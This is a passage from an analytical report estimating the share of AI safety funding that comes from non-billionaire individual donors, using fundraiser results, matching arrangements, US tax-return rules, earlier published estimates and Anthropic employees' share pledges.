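MIRI has mostly moved from technical research to warning the public about superintelligent AI. In December 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. SFF had agreed to match the first $1.6 million one-to-one (MIRI, 2025). About 350 individuals gave $1,802,437, enough to secure the whole match, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

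Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. It had raised over $2.1 million when its 2024–25 campaign closed on 19 January 2025, and it expected another $100,000 to $200,000. For 2026, Lightcone needed about $1.4 million to stay open and $2 million to carry on as before, and it aimed for $3 million.

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, raised $100,000 through Manifund, more than a third of its 2025 budget. Mox, a community space for people working on AI safety, raised $550,000 in 2025.

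| Campaign | Target | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, winter 2024–25 | $3 million | Over $2.1 million | – |
| PauseAI US, for 2025 | – | $100,000 | – |
| Mox, 2025 | $1.6 million to $3.6 million | $550,000 | – |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6 million | $1.8 million, plus $1.6 million match | About 350 |
| Lightcone, for 2026 | $2 million on Every.org | $1.46 million by 25 August 2026 | 69 |
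| PauseAI US, for software | $10,000 | $6,375 | 9 |

The figures for Lightcone's 2026 campaign come from its page on the donation site Every.org, so they may leave out gifts that arrived by other routes.

Targets are easier to find than results, but they are a bad substitute. Excluding matching money, MIRI raised 30% of its target and Lightcone raised about 70% in its first campaign. Mox raised about a third of the lowest of its three targets. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million for research on the transition to superintelligent AI. Including that amount in N would mean assuming that the campaign succeeded and that individuals provided all the money.

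Counts made during a campaign can fall well short of the final total. MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December, and 71% of the money came in after that, including $582,427 on 31 December. Its January count was just over $1.6 million, which rose to $1.8 million after MIRI added cheques posted before the deadline, employer matches, grants from donor-advised funds and other late payments.

Results from these campaigns also can't be generalised to the whole field. Lightcone depends on individuals because most large funders can't or won't support it. Its leaders report that staff at Coefficient Giving consider the work cost-effective but can't recommend grants because of political and reputational limits set by their funders. An organisation with a $70 million grant from Coefficient has much less reason to ask the public for money. Even if individuals supplied most of Lightcone's donations, we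 could infer very little from that about their share at Redwood Research.

Charities that raise money privately lead to an underestimate instead, because a list of public campaigns omits their donors. A charity might receive $300,000 from each of three supporters after a phone call, and the public would not know.

The figure of about $5.5 million for 2025 is the sum of MIRI's $1.8 million, Mox's $550,000 and roughly $3.1 million donated to Lightcone over about a year. Lightcone's part includes some institutional grants. It also funds a website that covers many subjects besides AI and a venue that hosts many kinds of event, so counting all of it as AI safety funding is generous.

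### Small donors and a few large ones

MIRI's donors gave an average of about $5,100. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money, averaging about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. The donor count is slightly too low because MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one person.

About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. The other 300 could have given at most $1.5 million in total, so the 50 must have given at least $0.3 million, a very loose lower bound. If the 300 gave $500 each, which is closer to the typical gift in the EA Survey, they contributed $150,000 and the 50 larger donors gave about $33,000 each.

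Lightcone's average on Every.org was much higher, at about $21,000 for each of the 69 supporters. Fifteen gifts of $100,000 would exceed the total. One couple commented on the campaign that they had given $100,000, about twice their gift the year before, mainly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies. Another person had given $100,000 the previous year but decided not to give this time because they were unenthusiastic about most of Lightcone's projects. Other commenters gave $1,000 or $5,000, and one had been giving a recurring $50. Lightcone named part of its campus after a donor who gave $150,000.

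PauseAI US may have received most of the $100,000 from one person. A supporter wrote in a comment on the group's appeal, copied over from Manifund, that they had donated $90,000. If that gift was part of the Manifund campaign, as seems likely, everyone else gave about $10,000 in total. By contrast, the nine people who contributed to the PauseAI US appeal for software gave about $700 each on average.

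The phrase "individual donors" can include billionaires. Lightcone's list of well-informed people who had donated to it or strongly recommended donating includes Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made very large fortunes in cryptocurrency. If either gave a large sum, some of the money that Lightcone attributes to private individuals may belong in L.

Some gifts are also hard to value. In its earlier campaign, Lightcone received shares in private companies, which it expected to sell later. For a tally of what people gave, the shares' estimated value on the day Lightcone received them fits better than the sale price. But a compiler working from Lightcone's cash receipts would use the sale price and might record the gift in a different year.

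### Matching money

Suppose donors give D dollars and a large funder adds m dollars for each of them, until donations reach a cap C. The campaign then raises

D + m × min(D, C)

If each donated dollar is matched with m dollars, donors contribute 1/(1 + m) of the total up to the cap, or 50% for a one-to-one match. Donations above the cap are unmatched, so the donors' share then rises.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised $3.4 million in its campaign. Individuals gave $1.8 million of this, or 53%, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) matched their gifts one to one up to a limit of $1.6 million. Counting the whole $3.4 million as gifts from the public would almost double the individuals' contribution. SFF's own grant list also includes the match, so adding SFF's grants to the campaign total would count $1.6 million twice.

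Lightcone's match for 2026 was only 12.5% of the first $2.6 million in donations, so SFF could add at most $325,000. Lightcone's progress bar includes the match, so a reading of $2 million would mean that donors had given about $1.78 million.

Tallinn and an associated organisation had earlier given Lightcone $1.7 million towards a legal settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, partly as an advance on future grants. Until Lightcone has worked off $1.29 million of this, Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends, which reduced the match from 25% to 12.5%.

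As a result, SFF's published figures for Lightcone are higher than the new money it receives. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records, lists $661,000 for Lightcone in SFF's 2025 round, plus $650,000 that SFF marked as a matching pledge. That $650,000 is exactly 25% of $2.6 million, the match before the halving. If Lightcone gets half of both amounts, it receives about $656,000 instead of $1.31 million. The difference barely affects L for the whole field, but it greatly affects any estimate of Lightcone's individual donations made by subtracting SFF's grants from its income.

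Not every match comes from a billionaire. PauseAI (2025), the international campaign group, asked for €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026, and said that "generous donors" would match contributions until Christmas. If those donors were worth less than $1 billion, both the contributions and the match belong in N. Employer matches belong in L, but MIRI includes them in its $1.8 million without publishing the amount. Employer matches can be significant for donors at technology companies. According to Lightcone, Google matches an employee's gift up to $10,000, so half of a $20,000 receipt might be company money.

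### When one gift is bigger than everyone else's

After MIRI's campaign, an anonymous donor offered it $2.9 million in January 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. The anonymous gift alone was 1.6 times the total from all 350 December donors. The $10 million clearly belongs in L, but nobody outside MIRI can tell how to classify the $2.9 million.

Cryptocurrency has produced even larger one-off gifts. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, in 2021 MIRI received $4 million from Buterin and the anonymous $15.6 million, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received its $665 million. Elon Musk had already given FLI $10 million in 2015, roughly the whole field's estimated spending in 2017.

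We can see how much these gifts matter by adding one more to a hypothetical year in which large funders give $80 million and non-billionaires give $4 million.

| Extra gift | Share if the donor is not a billionaire | Share if the donor is a billionaire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| $4 million | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| $15.6 million | 19.7% | 4.0% |
| $665 million | 89% | 0.5% |

When a gift is as large as Buterin's to FLI, the estimated share from non-billionaires depends almost completely on whether the donor was a billionaire on the day of the gift. That can be hard to establish for Buterin, because his fortune is largely in cryptocurrency and can cross the $1 billion line in either direction within a few months.

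Spreading a gift over the years in which the charity spends it makes the yearly figures less erratic. If MIRI had spent the $15.6 million evenly over five years, the gift would have added $3.1 million a year, and the share in the example would be 8.2% instead of 19.7%. But this requires knowing how fast the charity spends, and it measures who was paying for the field's work in a given year rather than who gave money that year. This report's total counts gifts in full in the year people make them, so the best approach is to publish the share with and without the largest gifts.

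These gifts also vary from year to year. MIRI received substantial support from cryptocurrency holders in past boom years, and it suspects that the falling market in late 2025 reduced such gifts to its December campaign. A multi-year average that includes 2021 would therefore be a poor guide to 2025, and a 2025 figure might not hold in the next boom.

### What a US tax return shows

American charities with income of at least $200,000 a year, or assets of at least $500,000, normally file Form 990, a public return, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Smaller charities can file a shorter form, and those with income of up to about $50,000 can send a notice with no financial figures. The return for 2025 was due in May 2026, but charities can get a six-month extension, so many would not have filed until November.

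The form has separate lines for government grants, membership dues, fundraising events and money from related organisations. Gifts from foundations, companies, pooled funds and individuals all go on one line for other contributions. A charity that gets $5 million from one foundation and a charity that gets $5 million from 10,000 people would enter the same amount on that line.

Schedule B, a separate part of the return, names large donors, usually those who gave $5,000 or more. A charity that passes the public support test may instead list only donors who gave at least 2% of the year's contributions, if that is more than $5,000. The IRS sees these names, but the public copy leaves them out. Private foundations' public returns must show both their donors and every grant they made.

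An estimator can take a charity's total contributions, subtract every grant that foundations and funds report having made to it, and treat the rest as an upper limit on what non-billionaire individuals gave. The remainder also includes billionaires' personal gifts and any institutional grants the estimator didn't find.

Lightcone's figures show how rough the result can be. It received about $3.1 million in donations over roughly a year. Subtracting the $661,000 grant on SFF's 2025 list leaves about $2.4 million, but if SFF paid only half of the grant, the remainder is about $2.8 million. Lightcone also had a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which reduces the remainder by an unknown amount.

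Fiscal sponsorship complicates this further, because a fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts donations on behalf of a project that lacks charitable status. Lightcone received about $1 million in 2025 for projects it sponsors, and that money belongs on Lightcone's return even though other teams spend it. Before PauseAI US had its own charitable status, Manifund was its fiscal sponsor and processed the donations to its $100,000 campaign. Those donations should therefore appear on Manifund's return, and adding the campaign total to the return would count them twice.

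Charities outside the United States generally don't file Form 990, so the method also misses British and European groups unless their own countries require similar accounts.

### The public support percentage

The IRS wants to know whether a charity really depends on the public or is one rich family's foundation under another name. Most charities that live on donations answer this in Part II of Schedule A, with a calculation that covers five years, ending with the year of the return. According to the form's instructions, the charity works through the following steps:

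1. It adds up its total support, T. This includes gifts, grants and investment income but leaves out fees for the charity's own services.
2. It counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of T. The limit applies to people, companies and private foundations alike, and a donor's close family counts as the same donor.
3. It counts grants from governments and from other publicly supported charities in full, unless the original donor earmarked the money for this charity.
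4. It divides the result by T.

If gⱼ is what private donor j gave over the five years and C is the money that counts in full, then

public support percentage = [Σ min(gⱼ, 0.02T) + C] / T

A US charity passes the IRS public support test if at least one third of its funding is public support. It can also pass with as little as 10% if other facts, such as continual fundraising from the public, count in its favour. Charities in their first five years tick a box instead of calculating a percentage, so many young AI safety groups don't report one.

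The sponsors of donor-advised funds are public charities. A grant that a donor recommends from such a fund legally comes from the sponsor, so it normally falls under step 3 and counts in full. In 2017, the IRS said it was considering treating these grants as gifts from the donor for this test.

Suppose a charity has total support of $10 million over five years, so the 2% limit is $200,000. A billionaire's foundation gave $5 million, one person worth $50 million gave $1 million, many small donors gave $1 million between them, and $3 million came from donor-advised funds.

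| Source | Given, $ million | Counts as public support | N, if billionaires funded the accounts | N, if non-billionaires did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| One individual | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Small donors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Donor-advised funds | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **4.4** | **2.0** | **5.0** |

The charity comfortably passes the public support test, at 44%. But the share of its funding from non-billionaire individuals could be from 20% to 50%, and the public part of the return doesn't have enough information to narrow that range.

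In a more extreme case, a charity funded entirely by ten non-billionaires who each give $1 million has a non-billionaire share of 100% but public support of 20%, because only $200,000 from each donor counts. Conversely, a charity whose entire $10 million came from one billionaire's donor-advised fund has public support of 100% and a non-billionaire share of zero.

The dollar amount of public support still sets an upper limit on the combined gifts of donors who each gave less than 2% of T, because those gifts count in full. In the example the limit is $4.4 million, far above the $1 million that small donors gave. Subtracting government grants and known grants from public charities lowers the limit. An estimator who could identify the $3 million from donor-advised fund sponsors would lower it to $1.4 million.

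The percentage is even harder to interpret for a charity that earns a lot from services. Such a charity may use a different test in Part III of the schedule, which can count fees as public support and doesn't count gifts from the biggest donors at all. Lightcone's venue took in about $3.2 million from clients in 2025, about as much as the organisation received in donations, so Lightcone's percentage could reflect conference bookings more than donors.

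### The test applied to MIRI and FLI

Enough is public about MIRI's recent gifts to apply the formula to them. This example counts only the December campaign and the two gifts that followed, so the result is not the percentage on MIRI's tax return, which depends on everything MIRI received in five years. The campaign and the two gifts total $16.3 million, so the 2% limit is about $326,000. The example assumes that no December donor gave more than that.

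| Source | Given, $ million | Counted if each donor paid directly | Counted if SFF's and the anonymous donor's money came through public charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| December donors | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| SFF match | 1.60 | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| Anonymous donor | 2.90 | 0.33 | 2.90 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 10.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Total** | **16.30** | **2.78** | **6.63** |
| **Public support** | | **17%** | **41%** |

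The same gifts from the same people therefore pass or fail the one-third test depending on which accounts the money went through. Routing the anonymous gift through a donor-advised fund, for example, would raise public support by about 16 percentage points. Whichever accounts were used, the non-billionaire share is about 11% if the anonymous donor is a billionaire and 29% if not, ignoring the employer matches in the December total.

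The 2021 gifts can also affect the actual percentage. A return for 2025 covers 2021 to 2025, so it includes the $19.6 million that MIRI received from two cryptocurrency holders in 2021. If those were direct gifts, each counts as public support only up to 2% of total support. Together they add at most four percentage points to the public support percentage, while making up a large part of total support. The return for 2026 covers 2022 to 2026, so it excludes the two gifts and includes Moskovitz's $10 million.

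One exception can hide such gifts completely. A charity may leave an "unusual grant" out of its public support percentage if the gift is unexpectedly large, comes from someone without close ties to the charity, and would otherwise endanger its public status. The charity excludes the grant from both the numerator and the denominator, so even the largest donation in its history can have no effect on the percentage.

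The Future of Life Institute (FLI) most clearly shows why the exception for unusual grants exists. If the $665 million counted as an ordinary gift from one donor, FLI would need about $303 million from other sources, all counted in full, to reach one third public support in a five-year period that includes 2021. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* report $45.2 million in contributions for 2025. Five years at that rate would total $226 million, and public support would reach only about 27% even if every dollar counted. FLI would have to pass the public support test in some other way, such as through the 10% rule or the exception for unusual grants.

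The $45.2 million is a problem for estimates of N because it is about 25 times what MIRI's December donors gave, and the accounts show it as a single line for contributions. If it all came from non-billionaires, which is very unlikely, it would exceed every estimate above for GWWC's donors. Much of it may not be new money. FLI had total assets of only $5.7 million at the end of 2025 and owed about $430,000 to related organisations. If one of those organisations holds some of the $665 million gift from 2021 and passes it to FLI year by year, the transfers would appear as contributions, and a tally that included them in 2025 would count that money a second time.

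## Headcount calculations and published guesses

Charities' accounts and tax returns rarely separate individuals' gifts from other money. Several people have therefore estimated the total by adding up gifts from donors they knew of or by multiplying a number of donors by an average gift. Their figures imply that individuals gave between $2 million and $10 million a year to AI safety. All of these estimates cover years before 2025, and none accounts for gifts from employees of AI companies. Staff at Anthropic alone have since pledged shares worth roughly $21 billion to charity.

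### Todd's figure for 2019

In early 2020, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated how much money each cause had received in 2019, and he published the results in 2021 in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* He guessed that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to long-term causes and to building the effective altruism community. To get this figure, he added up the medium-sized donors he knew about, rounded up a bit, and split the money among causes based on his impressions. He called the figure especially uncertain and spent little time on it because Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger, at about $260 million a year.

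In the same article, Todd puts AI funding from all sources at $40 million. He spread the $30 million over five lines of his table (AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks, other long-term work, and the community itself), which add up to about $120 million. If AI received a proportional part, about $10 million of its $40 million, or 25%, came from outside Open Philanthropy. Dividing the full $30 million by $40 million would wrongly suggest that individuals supplied three quarters of the money for AI safety.

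The 25% figure is an upper limit on the non-billionaire share, because "not Open Philanthropy" includes Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began making grants that year, and any other institution or billionaire Todd had in mind. The EA Survey suggests that community members gave $1.7 million to $5.25 million to AI safety in 2019. That fits Todd's guess if large funders supplied at least half of the $10 million.

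Todd also left out anyone who didn't explicitly give as part of effective altruism, since including them might have added billions of dollars spent on global health and climate change. This probably made little difference for AI in 2019, but it would matter more now that people with no link to the movement worry about AI.

Todd also used the $30 million to derive the article's animal welfare estimate. Effective altruism's animal welfare fund had received $9 million, compared with $11.6 million for its long-term and community funds, so Todd scaled the $30 million by that ratio and got $23 million. If the true starting figure were $15 million, the animal welfare estimate would fall to about $12 million.

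### McAleese's $1 million, twice

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimated that members of Giving What We Can (GWWC) gave about $1 million to AI safety. GWWC's members gave $22.7 million in total in 2021. McAleese assumed that about 10% of this, or $2.27 million, went to long-term charities, and that a little under half of that went to AI safety.

The 10% is close to the 11% of pledge donations that went to this kind of cause in 2020–2022, according to GWWC's records. McAleese gives no reason for the last step. Applying the same percentages to the $80 million that donors now record each year gives $3.5 million. That is below the $4.5 million low case calculated earlier from GWWC's data, mostly because platform donors give a larger share to reducing catastrophic risks than pledgers do.

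McAleese then adds a separate line for individual donors, "probably at least $1m per year", without a calculation. It follows a short list of very large gifts, including an anonymous $15.6 million to MIRI in 2021. That gift alone averages $1.7 million a year over the nine years from 2015 to 2023. If the donor wasn't a billionaire, $1 million is too low as a long-run average, though it could be right for a year without such a gift.

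The two lines total $2 million, which is 2.4% of 2023 funding when added to the $80 million from the three main funds. This excludes individuals' donations to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). If individuals supplied half of LTFF's AI safety grants in 2023, as they did of its income in 2022, they gave another $2.2 million and the share rises to 5%. Some of GWWC's $1 million went to LTFF, so it overlaps with the $2.2 million. If all $1 million went to LTFF, the share is 4%.

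### A reader's table for 2024

A reader who found the overview's presentation confusing turned it into a forecast for 2024. The reader first gave the total as $169 million, until someone else added up the rows and got $189 million.

| Source | 2024 forecast, $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 30 |
| AI companies | 30 |
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | 20 |
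| Jaan Tallinn | 20 |
| US National Science Foundation | 5 |
| LTFF, without Open Philanthropy's money | 2 |
| Nonlinear's fund and donors | 1 |
| GWWC | 1 |
| **Total** | **189** |

Only the last three rows could consist mainly of ordinary donors' money. They add up to $4 million, or 2% of the total. Without the government and company rows, the total is $134 million and the share is 3%. Later figures support a 2024 total of $252 million, which would make the share 1.6%.

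Even the $4 million may be too high. LTFF's row could include grants from SFF. Nonlinear runs a network through which AI safety projects can apply to many funders at once. Some of the field's largest funders belong to that network, so Nonlinear's row could include money that the table already counts elsewhere.

The row for FLI could change the result far more. The reader assumed that FLI could turn a cryptocurrency gift of about $600 million into $300 million of cash and spend it over ten years, or $30 million a year. They doubted that FLI would spend that much in 2024, and McAleese later put the figure at $5 million. The gift came from Vitalik Buterin, whose fortune has been close to $1 billion. Counting that row as non-billionaire money would raise the share from 3% to 25%.

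### Abramovitch's estimate for 2023

In late 2024 Marcus Abramovitch added up 2023 giving to all causes connected with effective altruism, to show how hard it would be for charities to depend less on Open Philanthropy. He counted $691 million from Open Philanthropy, $33 million from SFF, $15 million from Polaris Ventures, $14 million through EA Funds, $8.3 million through Animal Charity Evaluators, $1.5 million through Nonlinear's network and $15 million from individuals. He left out GiveWell's $318 million because many of its donors have no connection to the movement. Individuals supplied 2% of the $778 million total, and Open Philanthropy supplied 89%.

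Abramovitch based the $15 million on what he called rough math about GWWC donors, and he asked readers for a better number. GWWC recorded more than $80 million in donations in 2024. Using $80 million instead would raise the share to 9.5%, but that is too high, because part of the money went through GiveWell, which he excluded, or through EA Funds and Animal Charity Evaluators, which he counted separately.

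His figure is easier to defend if we leave out global health and climate change. The unofficial platform data from late 2024 show about $11 million a year for animal welfare, catastrophic risks and effective giving combined, and people also gave to these causes outside the platform. So $15 million was probably somewhat low, but not by a factor of five.

The 2% figure is for effective altruism as a whole and can't be applied to AI safety. If 12% to 35% of the $15 million went to AI safety, as the EA Survey suggests, individuals gave it $1.8 million to $5.3 million, or 2% to 6% of AI safety funding in 2023.

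### How much could people earning to give donate?

Abramovitch also asked how much the community could give if more of its members took well-paid jobs in order to donate. With P people in the community, a fraction e of them earning to give, and an average gift of g dollars, the capacity is

C = P × e × g

One estimate is based on 10,000 people, with 10% earning to give and each of those donating $25,000 to $50,000 a year. That comes to $25 million to $50 million a year, or 2.5% to 5% of the roughly $1 billion that the effective altruism movement directed annually.

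Abramovitch based his estimate of the average gift on American incomes. The top tenth of US earners make about $170,000 a year. A 25% tax leaves them about $127,500, and he thought living costs would make it difficult for them to donate more than $50,000. He expected the most committed people, in jobs such as trading and software, to give no more than $100,000 to $200,000 on average.

The other two inputs are just as uncertain:

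| People | Earning to give | Average gift | Capacity, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | $25,000–$50,000 | 25–50 |
| 10,000 | 15% (2024 survey) | $25,000–$50,000 | 37.5–75 |
| 2,500 (highly committed only) | 10% | $25,000–$50,000 | 6–12.5 |

Actual gifts look much smaller. Among people in the 2020 EA Survey who said they were earning to give, the median gift was $2,000 and the median share of income was 4.6%. About 13% gave nothing, and only about 30% gave a tenth of their income or more. But many had joined effective altruism recently, and those who had joined between 2009 and 2014 gave a median of around $20,000.

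It is tempting to put the $2,000 into the formula, which would reduce the capacity to $2 million. But a total is the number of people multiplied by the mean, and in heavy-tailed giving the mean can be many times the median. The survey's other results set a minimum for it. About 21% of the people earning to give gave at least $20,000. That alone makes the mean at least

0.207 × $20,000 ≈ $4,100

Another 19% gave between about $4,000 and $20,000, and 10% gave between $2,000 and about $4,000. Adding the least these people could have given, and the small amount given by those below the median, brings the minimum average to about $5,300 per person. So 1,000 such people gave at least $5 million, more than two and a half times the estimate based on the median.

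For the mean to reach $25,000, the top fifth would have to average roughly $100,000 each, which is plausible. Across everyone in the same survey who reported an amount, the mean was about $7,500, which is ten times the median excluding newcomers and 14 times the median including them. The same ratios would put the mean for people earning to give at $20,000 to $28,000. Abramovitch's lower figure therefore looks about right for actual giving, but people would have had to give about twice as much as they did to reach the upper one.

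If 12% to 35% of $25 million went to AI safety, that would be about $3 million to $9 million, or 0.5% to 2% of the 2025 total. The calculation also assumes that people give out of salaries. Someone who sells shares in a company they joined early can give more in a year than hundreds of well-paid engineers, and a headcount can easily miss such a donor. One commenter on a similar estimate for 2020 knew of a donor who gave about as much to animal welfare each year as Open Philanthropy did.

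### Anthropic's employees

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. In June 2026 the stock options it had granted were worth $98.2 billion on paper. Options worth $50.1 billion of that had vested, meaning that their holders had met the conditions for owning them. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how this wealth is divided, so outsiders can't tell how many employees have $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion.

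A commenter on Abramovitch's estimate pointed out that it ignored Anthropic's founders and early staff, and guessed, with very wide error bars, that they had set aside at least $1 billion for causes connected with effective altruism. The staff's pledges to all charities, excluding the founders' pledges, are now worth about 20 times that amount.

The reason is mostly the share price. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives share prices of $5.61 in March 2025, $14.10 in September 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November 2026, their third day of public trading. At that price, someone who set aside $100,000 worth of shares in March 2025 would have almost $1.6 million to give.

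Four pools of Anthropic shares are meant for charity or the public good, and they belong to different people. The values below use the share price on 23 November.

| Pool | Size | Value, $ billion | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 80% of seven people's equity | 118 | Billionaires (L) |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million shares | 74 | The company |
| Company match | More than 550 million shares | About 49 | The company (L) |
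| Staff pledges | About 240 million shares | About 21 | Mostly non-billionaires (N) |

*Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate from the technology news site TechCrunch that staff pledges were worth about $23 billion when the shares traded near $95. These pledges are the smallest of the four pools, at about 8% of the combined value, but they are the only pool that can add much to N.

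About half of the staff take part in the donation programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Spread evenly over 2,650 people, $21 billion would be about $8 million each, but the pledges are certainly not even. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff, whose job offers date from 17 May 2024 or later. TechCrunch estimated that the pledges would draw about $53 billion in matches, or 2.3 times their own value. If x is the part of the pledged shares that earns the higher rate, then

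3x + (1 − x) = 2.3

so x is about 65%. Fewer than 940 current employees can qualify for the higher rate, because that was the whole staff at the end of 2024. If former employees pledged little, these people pledged nearly $14 billion, an average of at least $14 million or so each. That puts many of them in the top band of donors in this report, if they give even a fraction of it to AI safety in a year. A few may be billionaires, in which case their pledges belong in L.

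### From pledged shares to grants

Some Anthropic employees have already donated shares. Protos reported that the company recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter of 2026 to match shares donated in August, and settled it in October with about 28 million shares. Employees gave about 9 million shares, worth $0.7 billion, if they all qualified for three-to-one matching, or about 28 million shares, worth $2 billion, if they all received one-to-one matching. Even the lower figure is more than large and pooled funds gave to AI safety in 2025.

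Very little of this counts as AI safety funding yet. The gifts could go to any cause, and outsiders don't know how much of the $0.7 billion to $2 billion came from the founders. Many employees use donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with vendors of these accounts, including Daffy, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In this report, the money counts only when the account pays an AI safety charity, and US law sets no deadline for that.

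Employees could also turn shares into cash before the listing. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for shareholders to sell about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for $4.66 billion in total. The sellers included chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, so the total overstates what ordinary employees received.

Since Anthropic's listing on 19 November, non-founder employees have been able to sell up to 10% of their holdings (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Eligible holders can transfer another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Most other restrictions last up to 180 days, and the founders' last up to 365 days. The main effect on donations should therefore begin in spring 2027.

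No breakdown of staff gifts by year and cause appears to be public, so the amount that staff gave to AI safety in 2025 is unknown. The shares they have now pledged would have been worth $3.4 billion at the September 2025 price. If 1% of that value had reached AI safety charities during the year, it would have added $34 million to N, several times the middle estimate for everyone in GWWC's records. But much of the staff joined in 2026, and a private company's shares are hard to sell. The figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars.

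### Would the share rise?

Many people expect a large increase in giving. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, according to KSL. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects people who work in AI to give sooner than earlier generations of rich donors, because they can already see the technology's effects. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch interviewed employees and institutions and concluded that much of the money would probably go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research.

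A large increase in non-billionaire donations would raise their share of funding less than proportionally, because the founders' and the company's money would grow too. If existing funders give $1.85 billion a year, as expected for 2026, and other non-billionaires give $20 million, the share starts at about 1%. This example also assumes that a certain percentage of each Anthropic pool reaches charities every year and, for illustration, that a third of that money goes to AI safety.

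| Paid out each year | Staff, $ million | Company match, $ million | Founders, $ million | Share if the founders give nothing yet | Share if the founders pay at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71 | 163 | 394 | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 353 | 815 | 1,971 | 12.3% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 707 | 1,630 | 3,942 | 17.3% | 8.9% |

If all three groups pay at the same rate, the share cannot exceed about 11%, because staff account for only that much of the combined pledges and matches. It would be higher if staff cared more about AI safety than the founders do, or if they gave faster, which is likely at first because the staff's restrictions end sooner. It would be lower if some of the largest staff donors turned out to be billionaires.

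### Reasons not to count on it

None of the founders' money is guaranteed. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Canelakes reports that the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Staff may also pledge shares and then not hand them over.

The value of the staff's pledges can change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at $97.17 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. The fall between the two closes reduced the pledges' value by about $2.3 billion, roughly four times what large and pooled funds gave to AI safety in 2025.

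Other causes will compete for the money. KSL quotes people who hope for more spending on extreme poverty and animal welfare, and reports that at least one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Historian Benjamin Soskis notes that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder and expects midsize donors to play an outsize role.

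In 2022 some people left well-paid jobs, from which they had been donating, to start AI safety groups with money from the FTX Future Fund. When the fund collapsed a few months later, more groups were competing for roughly the old amount of money. Anthropic is a very different company, but people who quit their jobs to start charities in expectation of Anthropic money could make the same mistake. This could reduce N in two ways, since they would stop giving and the gifts they expected may not arrive.

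Charities may also have trouble absorbing the money. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimated in 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient's three-person technical safety team chose more than $140 million of grants in 2025. An employee with $10 million to give and no adviser may leave it in a donor-advised fund.

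## A worked estimate for 2025 and why estimates differ

Non-billionaire individuals gave roughly $33 million to AI safety in 2025 (N), or about 6% of all AI safety funding. The true share is probably between 3% and 11%. No single record contains the $33 million, so it is the sum of gifts through platforms or by pledgers, direct gifts to charities, individuals' money in pooled funds, and gifts by clients of donor advisers. More than half of the $33 million depends on guesses about the wealth of donors who use a few funds and advisers.

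The same gift can appear in several records, so each dollar is counted once, in the first part listed above that fits. For example, a $1,000 gift to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) through Giving What We Can (GWWC) counts as a platform gift and not again under pooled funds.

### Platform and pledge gifts

GWWC's records suggest that its donors gave AI safety between $4.5 million and $16.9 million a year, with a middle estimate of $7.6 million. That range already depends on assumptions about donations with no clear cause area and about how much of the catastrophic-risk money went to AI.

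National fundraising platforms raised another $64 million for all causes. The central case assumes that 10% of this went to catastrophic risks, half of that went to AI safety, and pledgers had already reported half of those AI safety gifts to GWWC. This adds $1.6 million, for a total of about $9 million. The low case assumes pledgers had already reported all the gifts, so the total stays at $4.5 million. The high case also adds nothing, because the $16.9 million already includes every dollar whose cause is unknown.

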